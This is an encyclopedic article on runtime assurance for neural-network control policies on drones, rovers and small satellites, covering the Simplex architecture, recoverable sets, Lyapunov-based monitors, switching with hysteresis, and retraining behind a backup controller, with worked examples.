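# Runtime monitoring of learned control policies on small embedded computers

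## Learned policies on small computers and why they are monitored

Runtime monitoring of learned control policies is a field of control engineering that deals with drones, rovers, small satellites and similar machines in which a neural network computes the motor commands and a second, simpler program checks them before the motors carry them out. The network's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do in every situation. Even a network that steers very well and has passed all its tests can issue a command that wrecks the machine. The checking program overrides such commands. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance (RTA). On a small machine, the checking program usually has to share a computer of very limited capacity with everything else on board.

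### The control loop and the learned policy

All these machines run a control loop. Sensors measure the machine's state, a program computes a command, and actuators such as motors carry it out. The loop repeats at a fixed interval called the control period. The more quickly a machine can reach an unsafe state, the shorter this period must be. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) gives typical limits on the delay from sensor to actuator: 100 milliseconds for a self-driving car, a few milliseconds for the inner loop of a quadcopter, and 100 microseconds for the magnets of a fusion reactor. Sensing and actuation take up part of that time, so the computation must finish in less.

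A conventional controller computes its command from measurements using a formula that an engineer wrote, such as a torque proportional to the pointing error and to its rate of change. A learned policy replaces that formula with a trained function, a = π(s), where s is the list of measurements, a is the command, and π is usually a small neural network whose weights are set during training.

One way to train the network is reinforcement learning, in which it acts in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the expected total reward. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trained a rover this way to drive down a corridor. Its reward at each step was D − 1 + E, where D is the distance gained towards the goal, the −1 discourages standing still, and E is −100 for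 a collision, 300 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise. The penalty discourages collisions but does not rule them out.

The other common method is imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce a teacher's commands. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) combined the two methods in *RAPTOR*. They simulated 1,000 quadrotors with different masses, motors and sizes, trained a separate teacher for each by reinforcement learning, and then trained one network of 2,084 parameters to imitate all the teachers. The network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and it used less than a tenth of the available computing power even on the weakest of their processors.

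### Hardware by its budgets

Five limits determine what a small computer can run. The clock rate limits how many operations it performs per second. Flash is the permanent memory that holds the program and the network's weights, and RAM is the working memory for intermediate results. The computer draws its energy from the same battery that drives the motors. All computation for a control step must finish within the control period.

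A microcontroller combines a processor, flash memory and RAM on one cheap chip. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), which covers very small drones, gives the usual limits for such chips as under 1 megabyte of RAM and under 100 milliwatts of power. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy running on a microcontroller to steer the 4.2-kilogram satellite InnoCube in orbit. Newer microcontrollers include a circuit built for neural networks, and policies that process images now fit on them. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes one that occupies 1.2 megabytes and steers a palm-sized Crazyflie drone around obstacles.

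Jetson-class boards, named after Nvidia's product line, are complete small computers with a graphics processor and gigabytes of memory. They draw far more power than smaller embedded computers. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) cites up to 15 watts for the older Jetson TX2. The racing drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) carries a newer Jetson because it has to find the racing gates in camera images before its policy can act.

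A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has logic cells that the designer wires into a circuit for one computation, so it doesn't step through a fixed program. This makes it fast and regular but short of memory. Kresse and Lampert fitted their policies onto a low-end FPGA by training them with weights of only two or three bits.

| Hardware | Clock and memory | Power | Time to compute one command | Control period |
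|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite microcontroller (Djebko and colleagues) | 40 MHz, 256 kB RAM | – | 38 ms | 1 s |
| Nordic nRF54L15 microcontroller (Cao and colleagues) | 128 MHz | 0.7 to 1.0 mW | 10 to 259 µs | 10 or 20 ms |
| Jetson Orin NX (*SkyDreamer*) | 16 GB | – | 1.3 ms, plus 3 ms for the image | 11 ms |
| Artix-7 FPGA (Kresse and Lampert) | 100 MHz, about 115 kB on chip | 0.17 to 0.39 W | 0.2 to 243 µs | simulated tasks only |

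The rows are not directly comparable because the Jetson times are averages, the FPGA times leave out the first and last steps of the calculation, and the FPGA power figure is a design tool's estimate. Still, in every row with a real control period, the policy finishes well within it.

### How little a policy can cost

Cao and colleagues studied how small a policy can be and still pass a safety check. They used two tasks. In the cart-pole task, a cart on a rail must keep a hinged pole upright. In the other, the network sets the thrust of each rotor to fly a quadrotor to a given point. Every network had two hidden layers of equal width, from 2 to 32 neurons. The 4×4 cart-pole network takes in four measurements, outputs one force, and has 45 adjustable numbers.

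They trained these networks with an evolution strategy, a search that needs no derivatives. From the current weights θ it draws random directions ζ, simulates the policy with weights θ + ηζ and again with θ − ηζ, where η is a small step, and gives each version a score h: the reward it earned minus a penalty for every breach of a safety limit. The weights then move towards whichever side scored better:

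θ ← θ + (α/t) · Σ (h₊ − h₋) ζ

Here t is the number of versions tried and α sets the size of the move. When training ends, statistical model checking draws new scenarios at random, each with a starting state and a sequence of disturbances to sensors and motors. If the policy fails in any of them, the procedure adds those scenarios to the training set and restarts training. If the policy passes, the procedure widens the range of starting states and repeats the process until no wider range passes.

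The resulting guarantee is that, with 99 percent confidence, the policy breaks a safety limit or falls below a stated level of performance in at most 1 percent of scenarios. Confidence is limited to 99 percent because the sampled scenarios may happen to miss some of the policy's failures. In the simplest form of such a test, 459 independent runs without a failure are enough, because a policy that failed more than 1 percent of the time would pass them all with a probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1 percent.

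The evolution strategy found policies that passed at all five cart-pole sizes, and at three or four of the five quadrotor sizes, depending on the control frequency. Reinforcement learning with a safety penalty produced one passing cart-pole policy in ten attempts and no passing quadrotor policy. The comparison was uneven, however, because the evolution strategy could use up to 1,000 processor cores, while each reinforcement learning run had one.

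On the Nordic microcontroller the evolved policies cost almost nothing:

| Policy | Time per command | Flash | RAM | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 4×4 | 19.7 µs | 696 B | 40 B | 0.45 µJ |
| Cart-pole, 32×32 | 219.3 µs | 5,624 B | 256 B | 2.88 µJ |
| Quadrotor, 4×4 | 28.8 µs | 1,028 B | 96 B | 0.29 µJ |
| Quadrotor, 32×32 | 255.7 µs | 7,096 B | 256 B | 3.61 µJ |

At 50 commands per second, the 4×4 cart-pole network uses a thousandth of the processor's time. Its running time hardly varies, because the code performs the same operations for every input.

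In addition to pure networks, Cao and colleagues trained residual policies, in which the network only adds a correction to a fixed linear controller. In simulation the residual policies looked better for the quadrotor, and all of them passed the check, at every size and both frequencies. But when flown on a real quadrotor in an indoor cage, the best of them crashed at both frequencies, while the best pure network, which had the same guarantee, completed the course.

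Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which they had derived from an approximate model of the quadrotor and which degraded badly on the real one. The residual policy had beaten the pure network in a simulator that used the manufacturer's model. They warn that the guarantee is only as good as the simulation, and that a bias built into the design can stop it from holding on a physical machine. The random noise they added in training did not help because it averages out to zero, unlike the error in a consistently wrong model. The guarantee also applies only to one exact set of weights, so compressing the network afterwards to save memory voids it.

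A policy can therefore run in 40 bytes of RAM, at least for tasks this simple. But flights in a cage and a few test runs give little reason to trust either kind of policy.

### How a policy fails in service

The crash in the cage is one of several ways in which a policy that worked in training can go wrong.

A network can encounter states that were not covered in its training. When Nesti and colleagues doubled the speed commands of their rover's network, the rover began to weave towards the corridor walls, probably because the training had not included that speed. Such a failure can continue after its cause has been removed. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) reports tests on large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The experimenters locked a joint for a number of steps and then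 released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task, even though the joint was working again.

The simulator can differ from reality in ways engineers do not expect. Eschmann and colleagues found that errors in the simulated physics mattered less than delays in the drone's own software. They reproduced a vertical wobble they had seen on real drones when they delayed the velocity measurement in simulation by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A policy can still work despite a mismatch. On InnoCube, the reaction wheels, spinning masses that turn the satellite, sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up. The simulator did not model this fault, but the policy still brought the satellite to within one degree of its target.

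Sensors also fail. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) reports that a constant error of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second) in one gyroscope kept a four-legged robot from walking in all 16 trials. A monitor that relies on the same gyroscope receives the same incorrect readings.

Stored weights can change because cosmic rays and alpha particles occasionally flip a bit in memory, which *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) describes as a major source of temporary faults in computers that run neural networks. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit number format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸ and 1.0 into infinity, while flipping one of the last bits barely changes the value. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) found that most of the fatal faults in a network that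 detects anomalies on satellites came from that exponent bit. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, which take up space but allow it to repair single flips and detect double ones.

Finally, a correct command can arrive too late to be useful. This is mostly a danger when the policy shares a processor with a general-purpose operating system.

### Verification, testing and runtime assurance

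Verification before deployment tries to prove that a policy has some property for every input in a stated range. Testing looks for inputs on which the policy fails, and proves nothing about untested inputs. The statistical check of Cao and colleagues falls between the two because it bounds the failure rate, but only for scenarios like those it sampled.

Sampling is also impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 99 percent confidence by testing alone would take about 4.6 billion failure-free flight hours, by the same arithmetic that gave 459 runs above.

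Runtime assurance (RTA) works during operation, deals only with the machine's current state, and requires no proof about the network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety argument therefore gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they retrain the policy. The checking software still needs its own safety argument, which rests on a model of the machine that can be wrong, just as a simulator can, but this software is much simpler than the network. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that engineers using RTA still need some confidence in the policy itself.

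### A rover and a wall

The rover of Nesti and colleagues illustrates the parts of an RTA system. The primary controller, the untrusted component that normally has command, is a learned policy that turns three distances from a laser scanner into a forward speed and a turning rate. The backup controller is simple and trusted, and it only limits the speed or stops the rover. In every control period, the monitor determines whether the primary controller may keep command.

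To decide that, the monitor needs more than the rule "do not touch the wall". Suppose the rover drives at speed v, brakes with deceleration b and has a control period T. If the monitor lets one more command through, the rover covers about vT before the next chance to intervene, and then v²/2b while braking. So the primary controller may keep command only while the distance to the wall exceeds

vT + v²/2b

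A rover moving at 3 metres per second needs 1.8 metres to stop if it travels for one 0.1-second period before braking at an assumed 3 metres per second squared. If it is one metre from the wall, it is still in the constraint set (the states that break no safety rule at this moment), but it has left the recoverable set (the states from which the backup controller can still keep it safe), so a collision is unavoidable.

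Nesti and colleagues could not rely on a formula like this because their rover's wheels slipped on the corridor floor. They found their margins by experiment and set three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 metre per second. If an obstacle is in the inner zone, the rover stops until a person releases it. To test the zones, they replaced the network's output with a constant command to drive straight at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped short of it. When they threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the stop command followed within one control period.

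Protection at the sides was weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so generous side margins would have caused many false trips, which are interventions when the primary controller's command was safe. The researchers therefore made the side zones smaller and argued that this was enough because the network could never command more than 1 metre per second. That argument relies on the network, the component the monitor is meant to guard against, and their own experiment with doubled speed commands removed the limit. The rover completed that run without a collision, but one run is little evidence that the margin was adequate.

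A rover has a simple fallback because it can stop. The InnoCube satellite's fallback is just as simple. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis, the monitor shuts the policy off and lets the satellite drift, which is harmless because its solar panels generate enough power even while it tumbles. A quadrotor falls if its controller is shut off, so its backup controller has to be able to fly.

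## Switching to a backup controller: the Simplex architecture

The rover one metre from the wall had not broken any rule, but it could no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. For a monitor to switch to a backup controller in time, its designers must first work out the states from which that controller can still succeed.

### What the backup can still save

Engineers write each safety rule as a function φ of the machine's state x, chosen so that φ(x) is zero or positive as long as the machine obeys the rule. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. With rules φ₁, φ₂ and so on, the constraint set is

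C = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i }

The recoverable set, which many papers call the safe set, belongs to one particular backup controller:

R = { x : if the backup takes over at x, the machine stays in C from then on }

Weaker brakes shrink R but don't change C. Even an ideal backup cannot make R as large as C, because actuators have limits. Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a spacecraft that drifts towards an obstacle and can accelerate by at most 1 unit in either direction. At distance d and closing speed v, no controller can prevent a collision unless v² ≤ 2d. Faster states at that distance are still in C because the spacecraft hasn't collided yet, but they all lead to a collision. The viability kernel is the largest set of states that any controller could keep safe, and it always contains R.

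While the backup is in control, a machine that starts in R stays in R, and the whole method depends on this property. If the machine reached a state from which the backup would later fail, the backup would also have failed from the starting state, so the starting state would not have been in R.

### Sha's design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, wanted to let factories and armed forces change control software while it was running. He did not have neural networks in mind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. The usual protection, in which several computers run the same program and vote, makes such changes harder.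 If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the rest outvote the upgraded ones and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues got around this by dropping the requirement that the controllers agree. In their design, called Simplex, two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both meet the same safety requirements. They demonstrated it with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited the audience to rewrite the controller while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that the new code could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues later applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films on semiconductors (*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, 1998).

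Like the rover's system, a Simplex system has a primary controller, a backup controller and a monitor. Engineers must verify the backup and the monitor, and know the backup's recoverable set. The monitor passes the primary controller's commands to the actuators until a command would take the machine out of that set.

A later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that can't be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list but not to add, delete or alter items. A checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the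 output is always correct however bad the fast program is.

Unlike a sorted list, a motor command often can't be checked for correctness before it is used. Sha's monitor instead checks the state the command would lead to, and allows a doubtful command if the simple controller could still handle that state. He cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight control software should keep the aircraft within the states that a second controller can stabilise. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years.

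### Why the policy drops out of the proof

The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the machine is in R at the start of a control period. The monitor computes where the policy's command would take the machine by the end of the period. If the machine would end in R and break no rule on the way, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over, which keeps the machine in R. In both cases the machine is in R when the next period starts. So a machine that starts in R never leaves it, and since R lies inside C, the machine never breaks a rule.

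A fast machine can clip an obstacle in the middle of a period and still be in a good state at the end of it, so checking only its state at the end is not enough. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) therefore require that every state within the period be safe and that every state the machine could be in at the end be recoverable.

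The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it holds even if the policy is untrained or a flipped memory bit has corrupted its weights. A bad policy still damages the mission, because the backup controller is then in control most of the time.

The proof depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. The machine must be in R when the policy first takes command. A drone thrown into the air may not be. The monitor's model must predict the machine's motion, or at least bound it, and the sensors must report the true state. Sha adds three requirements for the software: faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must keep working despite the faults the designers assumed. In the 1995 design, the backup had its own protected memory and could run at a higher priority than the policy. Newer systems sometimes separate the two with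 a hypervisor, a program that divides one processor into several virtual ones.

A machine may also need several monitors, and a separate proof for each is then not enough. Phan, Yang and colleagues give the example of a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the mission planner's backup sends the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the navigation software takes a route the battery has enough charge for, and only the backup navigator guarantees such a route. The navigator must therefore switch to its backup at the same moment as the planner, even if its own monitor has detected no fault. Hobbs and colleagues describe a different problem, in which two monitors trigger conflicting manoeuvres. An aircraft that responds to the most urgent danger first might enter a no-fly zone while avoiding the ground.

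### What delay costs a rover

The earlier stopping formula assumes that a rover holds its speed until the brakes come on, but a learned policy may be accelerating the rover when the monitor triggers a stop.

Take a rover moving towards a wall at v = 2 metres per second, with a backup that brakes at b = 4 metres per second squared. With no delay, it stops within

v²/2b = 4/8 = 0.50 m

Now let τ be the time between the measurement the monitor acts on and the moment the backup's command reaches the wheels, and let the policy accelerate at up to a = 4 metres per second squared during that time. The rover covers vτ + aτ²/2 before it starts to brake, and it brakes from the higher speed v + aτ. The monitor must therefore switch while the distance to the wall is still at least

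D = vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/2b

With τ = 50 milliseconds, the rover travels 0.105 metres and reaches 2.2 metres per second. Braking then takes 0.605 metres, so the monitor must switch at 0.71 metres. With τ = 5 milliseconds, it must switch at 0.52 metres.

When a and b are equal, as they are here, the formula simplifies to D = v²/2b + 2vτ + aτ². The delay adds distance mainly through the term 2vτ. Half of this term is the distance the rover would cover at constant speed during the delay, and the other half is the extra braking distance for the speed it gains.

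The difference of 19 centimetres is space the policy may not use with the slow monitor. In a square room three metres across, a rover (treated as a point) can drive at 2 metres per second in any direction within an area of about 2.5 square metres with the slow monitor, and about 3.8 with the fast one. The loss can also be measured in speed. At 0.6 metres from a wall, the slow monitor would allow 1.8 metres per second and the fast one 2.15.

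If the monitor can replace only the next command, the delay is at least 50 milliseconds in a control loop that runs 20 times a second and at least 5 milliseconds in one that runs 200 times a second. Redundant computers add to this delay. In the three-computer version of Simplex that Sha and colleagues built, the voters could take up to two sampling periods to remove a faulty controller after its violation became detectable.

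Part of the loss comes from assuming the worst about the policy, and a monitor can avoid that part by checking the actual command. If the policy asks the rover to hold its speed for the next 50 milliseconds, the rover needs 0.60 metres instead of 0.71. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to make the test. The first ignores the command and shrinks R by the most the state could change in one step. The second simulates one step with the proposed command, which requires a model that predicts exactly. The third allows for uncertainty by computing every state the machine might reach in one step. The first needs the least processor time but gives up the most space, and that loss grows with the control period, which may already be long on a small computer.

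### Storing the recoverable set as one inequality

The rover's recoverable set came from a braking formula. Most machines have no such formula, and their engineers may look for a Lyapunov function instead. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the backup's resting point, positive everywhere else, and falling whenever the backup is in control and the machine is not yet at rest. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves much like this. Because V cannot rise under the backup, a machine that starts with V ≤ c stays within V ≤ c. So if every state with V ≤ c obeys the safety rules, all of those states are recoverable.

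Hobbs and colleagues give a small example. A mass has position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the rules keep both of them between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square. The backup accelerates the mass by −x₁ − x₂, like a spring with a damper. Their Lyapunov function is

V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

To check it, note that x₁ changes at the rate x₂, and x₂ at the rate −x₁ − x₂. Putting these into the derivative of V makes the mixed terms cancel, and V changes at the rate

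−0.2x₁² − 2x₂²

which is negative everywhere except at the resting point. The curve V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the square, so the monitor can store a recoverable set as a single inequality:

h(x) = 1 − V(x) ≥ 0

The monitor then switches to the backup controller when h(x) < ε. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, since their explanation has the backup act near the boundary.) The margin ε must be larger than the maximum possible drop in h before the backup's command takes effect. Alternatively, the monitor can predict the next state and test whether h is still non-negative there.

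Evaluating V takes little computation or memory. A quadratic V for a machine with n state variables has n(n+1)/2 coefficients. A quadrotor described by 12 variables (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) needs 78 coefficients, which occupy 312 bytes as 32-bit numbers. Each evaluation requires about 150 multiplications, which take microseconds on a chip like the Nordic microcontroller that Cao and colleagues ran their policies on.

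The monitor again gives up some recoverable states. The ellipse covers about 69 percent of the square, and only some of the states outside it, such as one at the right edge moving right, are beyond saving. In this example the designer could raise the threshold from 1 to about 1.09 before the ellipse touched the square. With many state variables the loss can be much worse, and finding a V at all may be hard. For machines whose equations of motion are polynomials, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for one automatically. The search takes a moderate to large amount of computation, which is done on the designer's computer and not on the machine. It must also take the limits of the actuators into account. If the motors cannot carry out the backup's commands in full, the backup is in effect a different controller, and the proof does not apply to it.

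Hobbs and colleagues recommend leaving a buffer between the set the monitor enforces and the full recoverable set, in case a gust or bump pushes the machine out of the enforced set. This is easy with a Lyapunov function V. If the monitor enforces a smaller ellipse inside the recoverable one, the backup controller can return the machine to it from anywhere in the buffer, because V keeps falling there. When engineers cannot find a large enough recoverable set in advance, a monitor can predict the machine's path under the backup controller during operation.

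### Handing control back

According to Phan, Grosu and colleagues, once a primary controller lost command in the original Simplex design, it stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it.

Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup keeps command until a separate release condition holds, which may be a set time, a particular machine state, or an operator's approval. Nesti and colleagues' rover latches when an obstacle enters its inner zone, because it then waits for a person. An unlatched system returns command to the policy as soon as the switching condition no longer holds.

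Unlatched switching tends to produce chatter. If a policy keeps accelerating towards the wall, the backup brakes for one period at the boundary, which brings the rover just inside the permitted region. The policy then regains control and accelerates, the backup brakes again, and the motors go from full forward to full reverse many times a second. The rover stays safe, but the switching wears out the actuators and the mission makes no progress.

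The common remedy is hysteresis, which uses two thresholds. The backup takes over when h(x) < ε₁ and returns control to the policy only when h(x) > ε₂, where ε₂ > ε₁, so the machine has to move some distance into the recoverable set before the policy resumes. Another remedy is a dwell time, a minimum time in one controller before the next switch. In a Simplex system, only the backup can safely have a dwell time. If the policy had one too, the monitor could not intervene during it, and the margin would have to be large enough to cover the whole period.

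Switching frequently between two controllers can drive a machine out of control, even if either controller alone would bring it to rest. For example, a cart of mass 1 moves along a track, where friction slows it with a force of 0.1 times its speed. A soft controller pulls the cart towards the centre with a force equal to its displacement p, and a stiff controller pulls with a force of 4p. With either controller alone, the cart moves back and forth in smaller and smaller swings until it comes to rest.

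If the soft controller acts while the cart moves away from the centre and the stiff one acts while it moves back, the cart gains speed with each half-swing. Suppose it leaves the centre at speed s. The soft controller is slow to stop it, so it travels a distance of about 0.93s. The stiff controller then pulls it back hard, and it passes the centre at a speed of about 1.92 times that distance, or 1.78s, which is a gain of 78 percent. After ten half-swings, or about 23 seconds, the cart is moving more than 300 times as fast as at the start.

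A long enough dwell time prevents this. One soft phase and one stiff phase together can at most roughly double the size of the swings, and friction halves them in about 14 seconds. If each pair of phases lasts longer than that, the swings die out regardless of when the switches happen. But this holds only if both controllers are stable on their own, which is usually unproven for a learned policy.

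The Simplex proof does not need to rule out growing oscillations caused by alternating between the controllers, because the monitor checks in every period that the machine remains recoverable, and the backup takes over at the boundary of R. The alternation can still keep the machine swinging inside R forever. Phan, Grosu and colleagues therefore treat the rule for returning command to the policy as a matter of performance, provided that the policy never regains command in a state where the monitor would have to switch away immediately.

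A controller with internal state also needs time to update that state before it takes over, or its first commands may jolt the system. For upgrades, Sha and colleagues had the new controller compute commands from live data without applying them, and gave it control only once those commands had settled.

### Retraining the policy while the backup drives

A policy that has proposed an unsafe command may well propose it again in the same situation. Phan, Grosu and colleagues therefore added a retraining program to Simplex to create the Neural Simplex Architecture. While the backup is in control, the policy runs in shadow mode. It still proposes a command in every period, and the retraining program simulates one step to determine where that command would have led. Commands that would have taken the system out of the recoverable set receive a large penalty, and others receive the usual reward.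 The program adjusts the network's weights after each step, and the policy eventually regains control.

The design was tested on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The rover had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a braking deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needed 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It also had to keep 0.2 metres of clearance, plus 1 centimetre to allow for blind spots between the sensors. At top speed, the rover is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

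They required 0.81 metres before handing back command. The additional 0.4 metres provides hysteresis. It is the distance the rover can cover at top speed in five periods of 0.1 seconds, so it also guarantees a dwell time of at least four periods before the monitor has to intervene again. For their other test problems they used a more elaborate rule, which simulates the policy some steps ahead and hands back command only if no step would trigger a switch. The extra computation matters on a small computer, because each simulated step requires another evaluation of the network.

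The initial training had taken five million steps. The researchers then ran the system from 10,000 random starting points. The monitor switched to the backup in 456 of those runs, which gave about 71,000 retraining steps. Afterwards they tested each version of the policy without any monitor, from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Retraining steps | Runs that left the recoverable set | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target |
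|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 steps of retraining helped more than three million additional steps of ordinary training, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the machine actually meets.

A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. Its backup can only switch the pump off, since no controller can remove insulin it has already given. The policy was deliberately undertrained, and on its own it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none, and the average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402.

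A monitor that hides a policy's mistakes from the training algorithm leaves the policy dependent on the monitor. A side experiment with an inverted pendulum compared two ways of training a policy behind a monitor. In the first, the training algorithm received the backup's command in place of each unsafe proposal, as if the policy had chosen it. In the second, it received the unsafe proposal with a penalty, and the run ended. In tests from 1,000 starting states, policies trained the first way made an unrecoverable proposal every time, while those trained the second way never did. The result was the same for both training algorithms tested.

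These results support the idea, but they come from simulations in which the monitor had access to the full state of the machine. The rover's obstacles were also the same in training and testing. Retraining needs far more memory than monitoring does. The experiments used a pool of one million samples, and each rover sample holds two states of 36 numbers, a command and a reward, which comes to about 300 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. That fits on a Jetson-class board but not on a microcontroller. Retraining also invalidates any statistical guarantee like that of Cao and colleagues, though not the Simplex proof.

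### A wrapper that guarantees arrival

The Simplex proof does not require the machine to reach a goal, so a rover that stands still in the middle of a room satisfies it. The CALF-Wrapper, presented in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, November 2026), switches between a learned policy and a trusted fallback controller to guarantee that the machine eventually reaches a goal and stays there. It does not check for collisions or other rule violations.

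The wrapper uses the critic, a second network that many reinforcement learning algorithms train together with the policy to estimate the total future reward from a given state. The wrapper stores the critic's best value so far, v†. At each step, the policy controls the machine if the critic's current value exceeds v† by at least a fixed amount ν, and the current value then replaces v†. Otherwise, the policy may still be chosen at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback acts in all other cases and whenever the machine is already at the goal.

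The wrapper caps the critic's output, so the record can rise by ν only a limited number of times. The probabilities of the random draws add up to a finite sum, so with probability 1 the draws select the policy only finitely many times. The fallback therefore eventually takes over for good. If the fallback reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination. This guarantee holds even if the critic is badly wrong, just as the Simplex guarantee holds even if the policy is. When Malaniya and colleagues added random noise of up to 200 times ν to the critic, the machine still reached its goal in every trial, though its reward was clearly lower in two of the four tasks.

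But "eventually" can be too late for a task with a time limit. In one simulated task, a robot had 1,000 steps to collect a moving treasure and reach a goal. When a well-trained policy was set to control the robot for at least half of the steps on average, the robot ended at the goal in 98 percent of trials. Raising that minimum to 70 percent reduced the figure to 6 percent. The theorem applies to both settings, but in the second the fallback took over too late for the robot to reach the goal in time.

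Malaniya and colleagues recommend a cautious setting they call Guarded, with which the machine reached the goal in all trials of all four tasks. The table gives average rewards over 100 trials (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, the share of trials that ended at the goal:

| Task and policy | Policy alone | Fallback alone | CALF-Wrapper, Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, well trained | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) |
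| Cart-pole swing-up, well trained | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, well trained | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained | −5,824 (5%) | −660 (100%) | −1,889 (100%) |

A good policy combined with the fallback can do better than either alone. In the last row, the wrapper ensured arrival despite a poor policy, but the fallback alone would have achieved a much better reward. The guarantee covers only arrival, so an engineer still has to find out whether the policy is worth including.

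The measured overhead is small. A complete decision took at most 0.27 milliseconds, and the wrapper added at most 0.19 milliseconds to the time for the policy alone. Almost all of the added time went into evaluating the critic, while the wrapper's comparisons and the fallback's calculations took less than 0.0001 milliseconds. In some settings the wrapper saved a microsecond or two, because a critic that needs only the state lets the computer skip the policy whenever the fallback acts.

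Malaniya and colleagues measured these times on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card, so the results do not carry over to a drone. On a microcontroller, the critic would need roughly as much time and memory as a second network. If it were as large as the biggest quadrotor policy of Cao and colleagues, it would add about a quarter of a millisecond, which fits easily within a control period of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and some 7 kilobytes of flash. The method also requires a fallback that provably reaches the goal on the real machine, which is harder to provide. A drone would also need a separate monitor to prevent collisions, and if that monitor kept taking control, the drone might no longer be guaranteed to reach the goal. Malaniya and colleagues leave to future work a method that guarantees both reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

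## Predicting ahead within one control period

For many machines, designers cannot find a Lyapunov function that covers a useful share of the recoverable set. The monitor can instead apply the set's definition more directly by simulating the machine under the backup controller in every control period, starting from the current state, and checking whether the simulated machine breaks a rule.

The simulation has to end at some point, but a recoverable state must stay safe from then on. Hobbs and colleagues close this gap with a backup set B, a small set of states in which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For a rover, B can be standing still in a free spot. An aircraft can't stop, so its backup set may be a circle in clear air. If x_b(t) is the simulated state after t seconds under the backup, the current state passes when

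x_b(t) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x_b(T) ∈ B

In the previous section's example of a mass on a damped spring, V is 1.70 at position 0.9 and velocity −0.9, so this state fails the stored inequality V ≤ 1. In simulation, the backup brings the mass into the ellipse after about 0.43 seconds, and the mass stays inside the square on the way. A monitor that predicts ahead, with the ellipse as its backup set, can therefore accept this state.

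### A stored formula or a simulation

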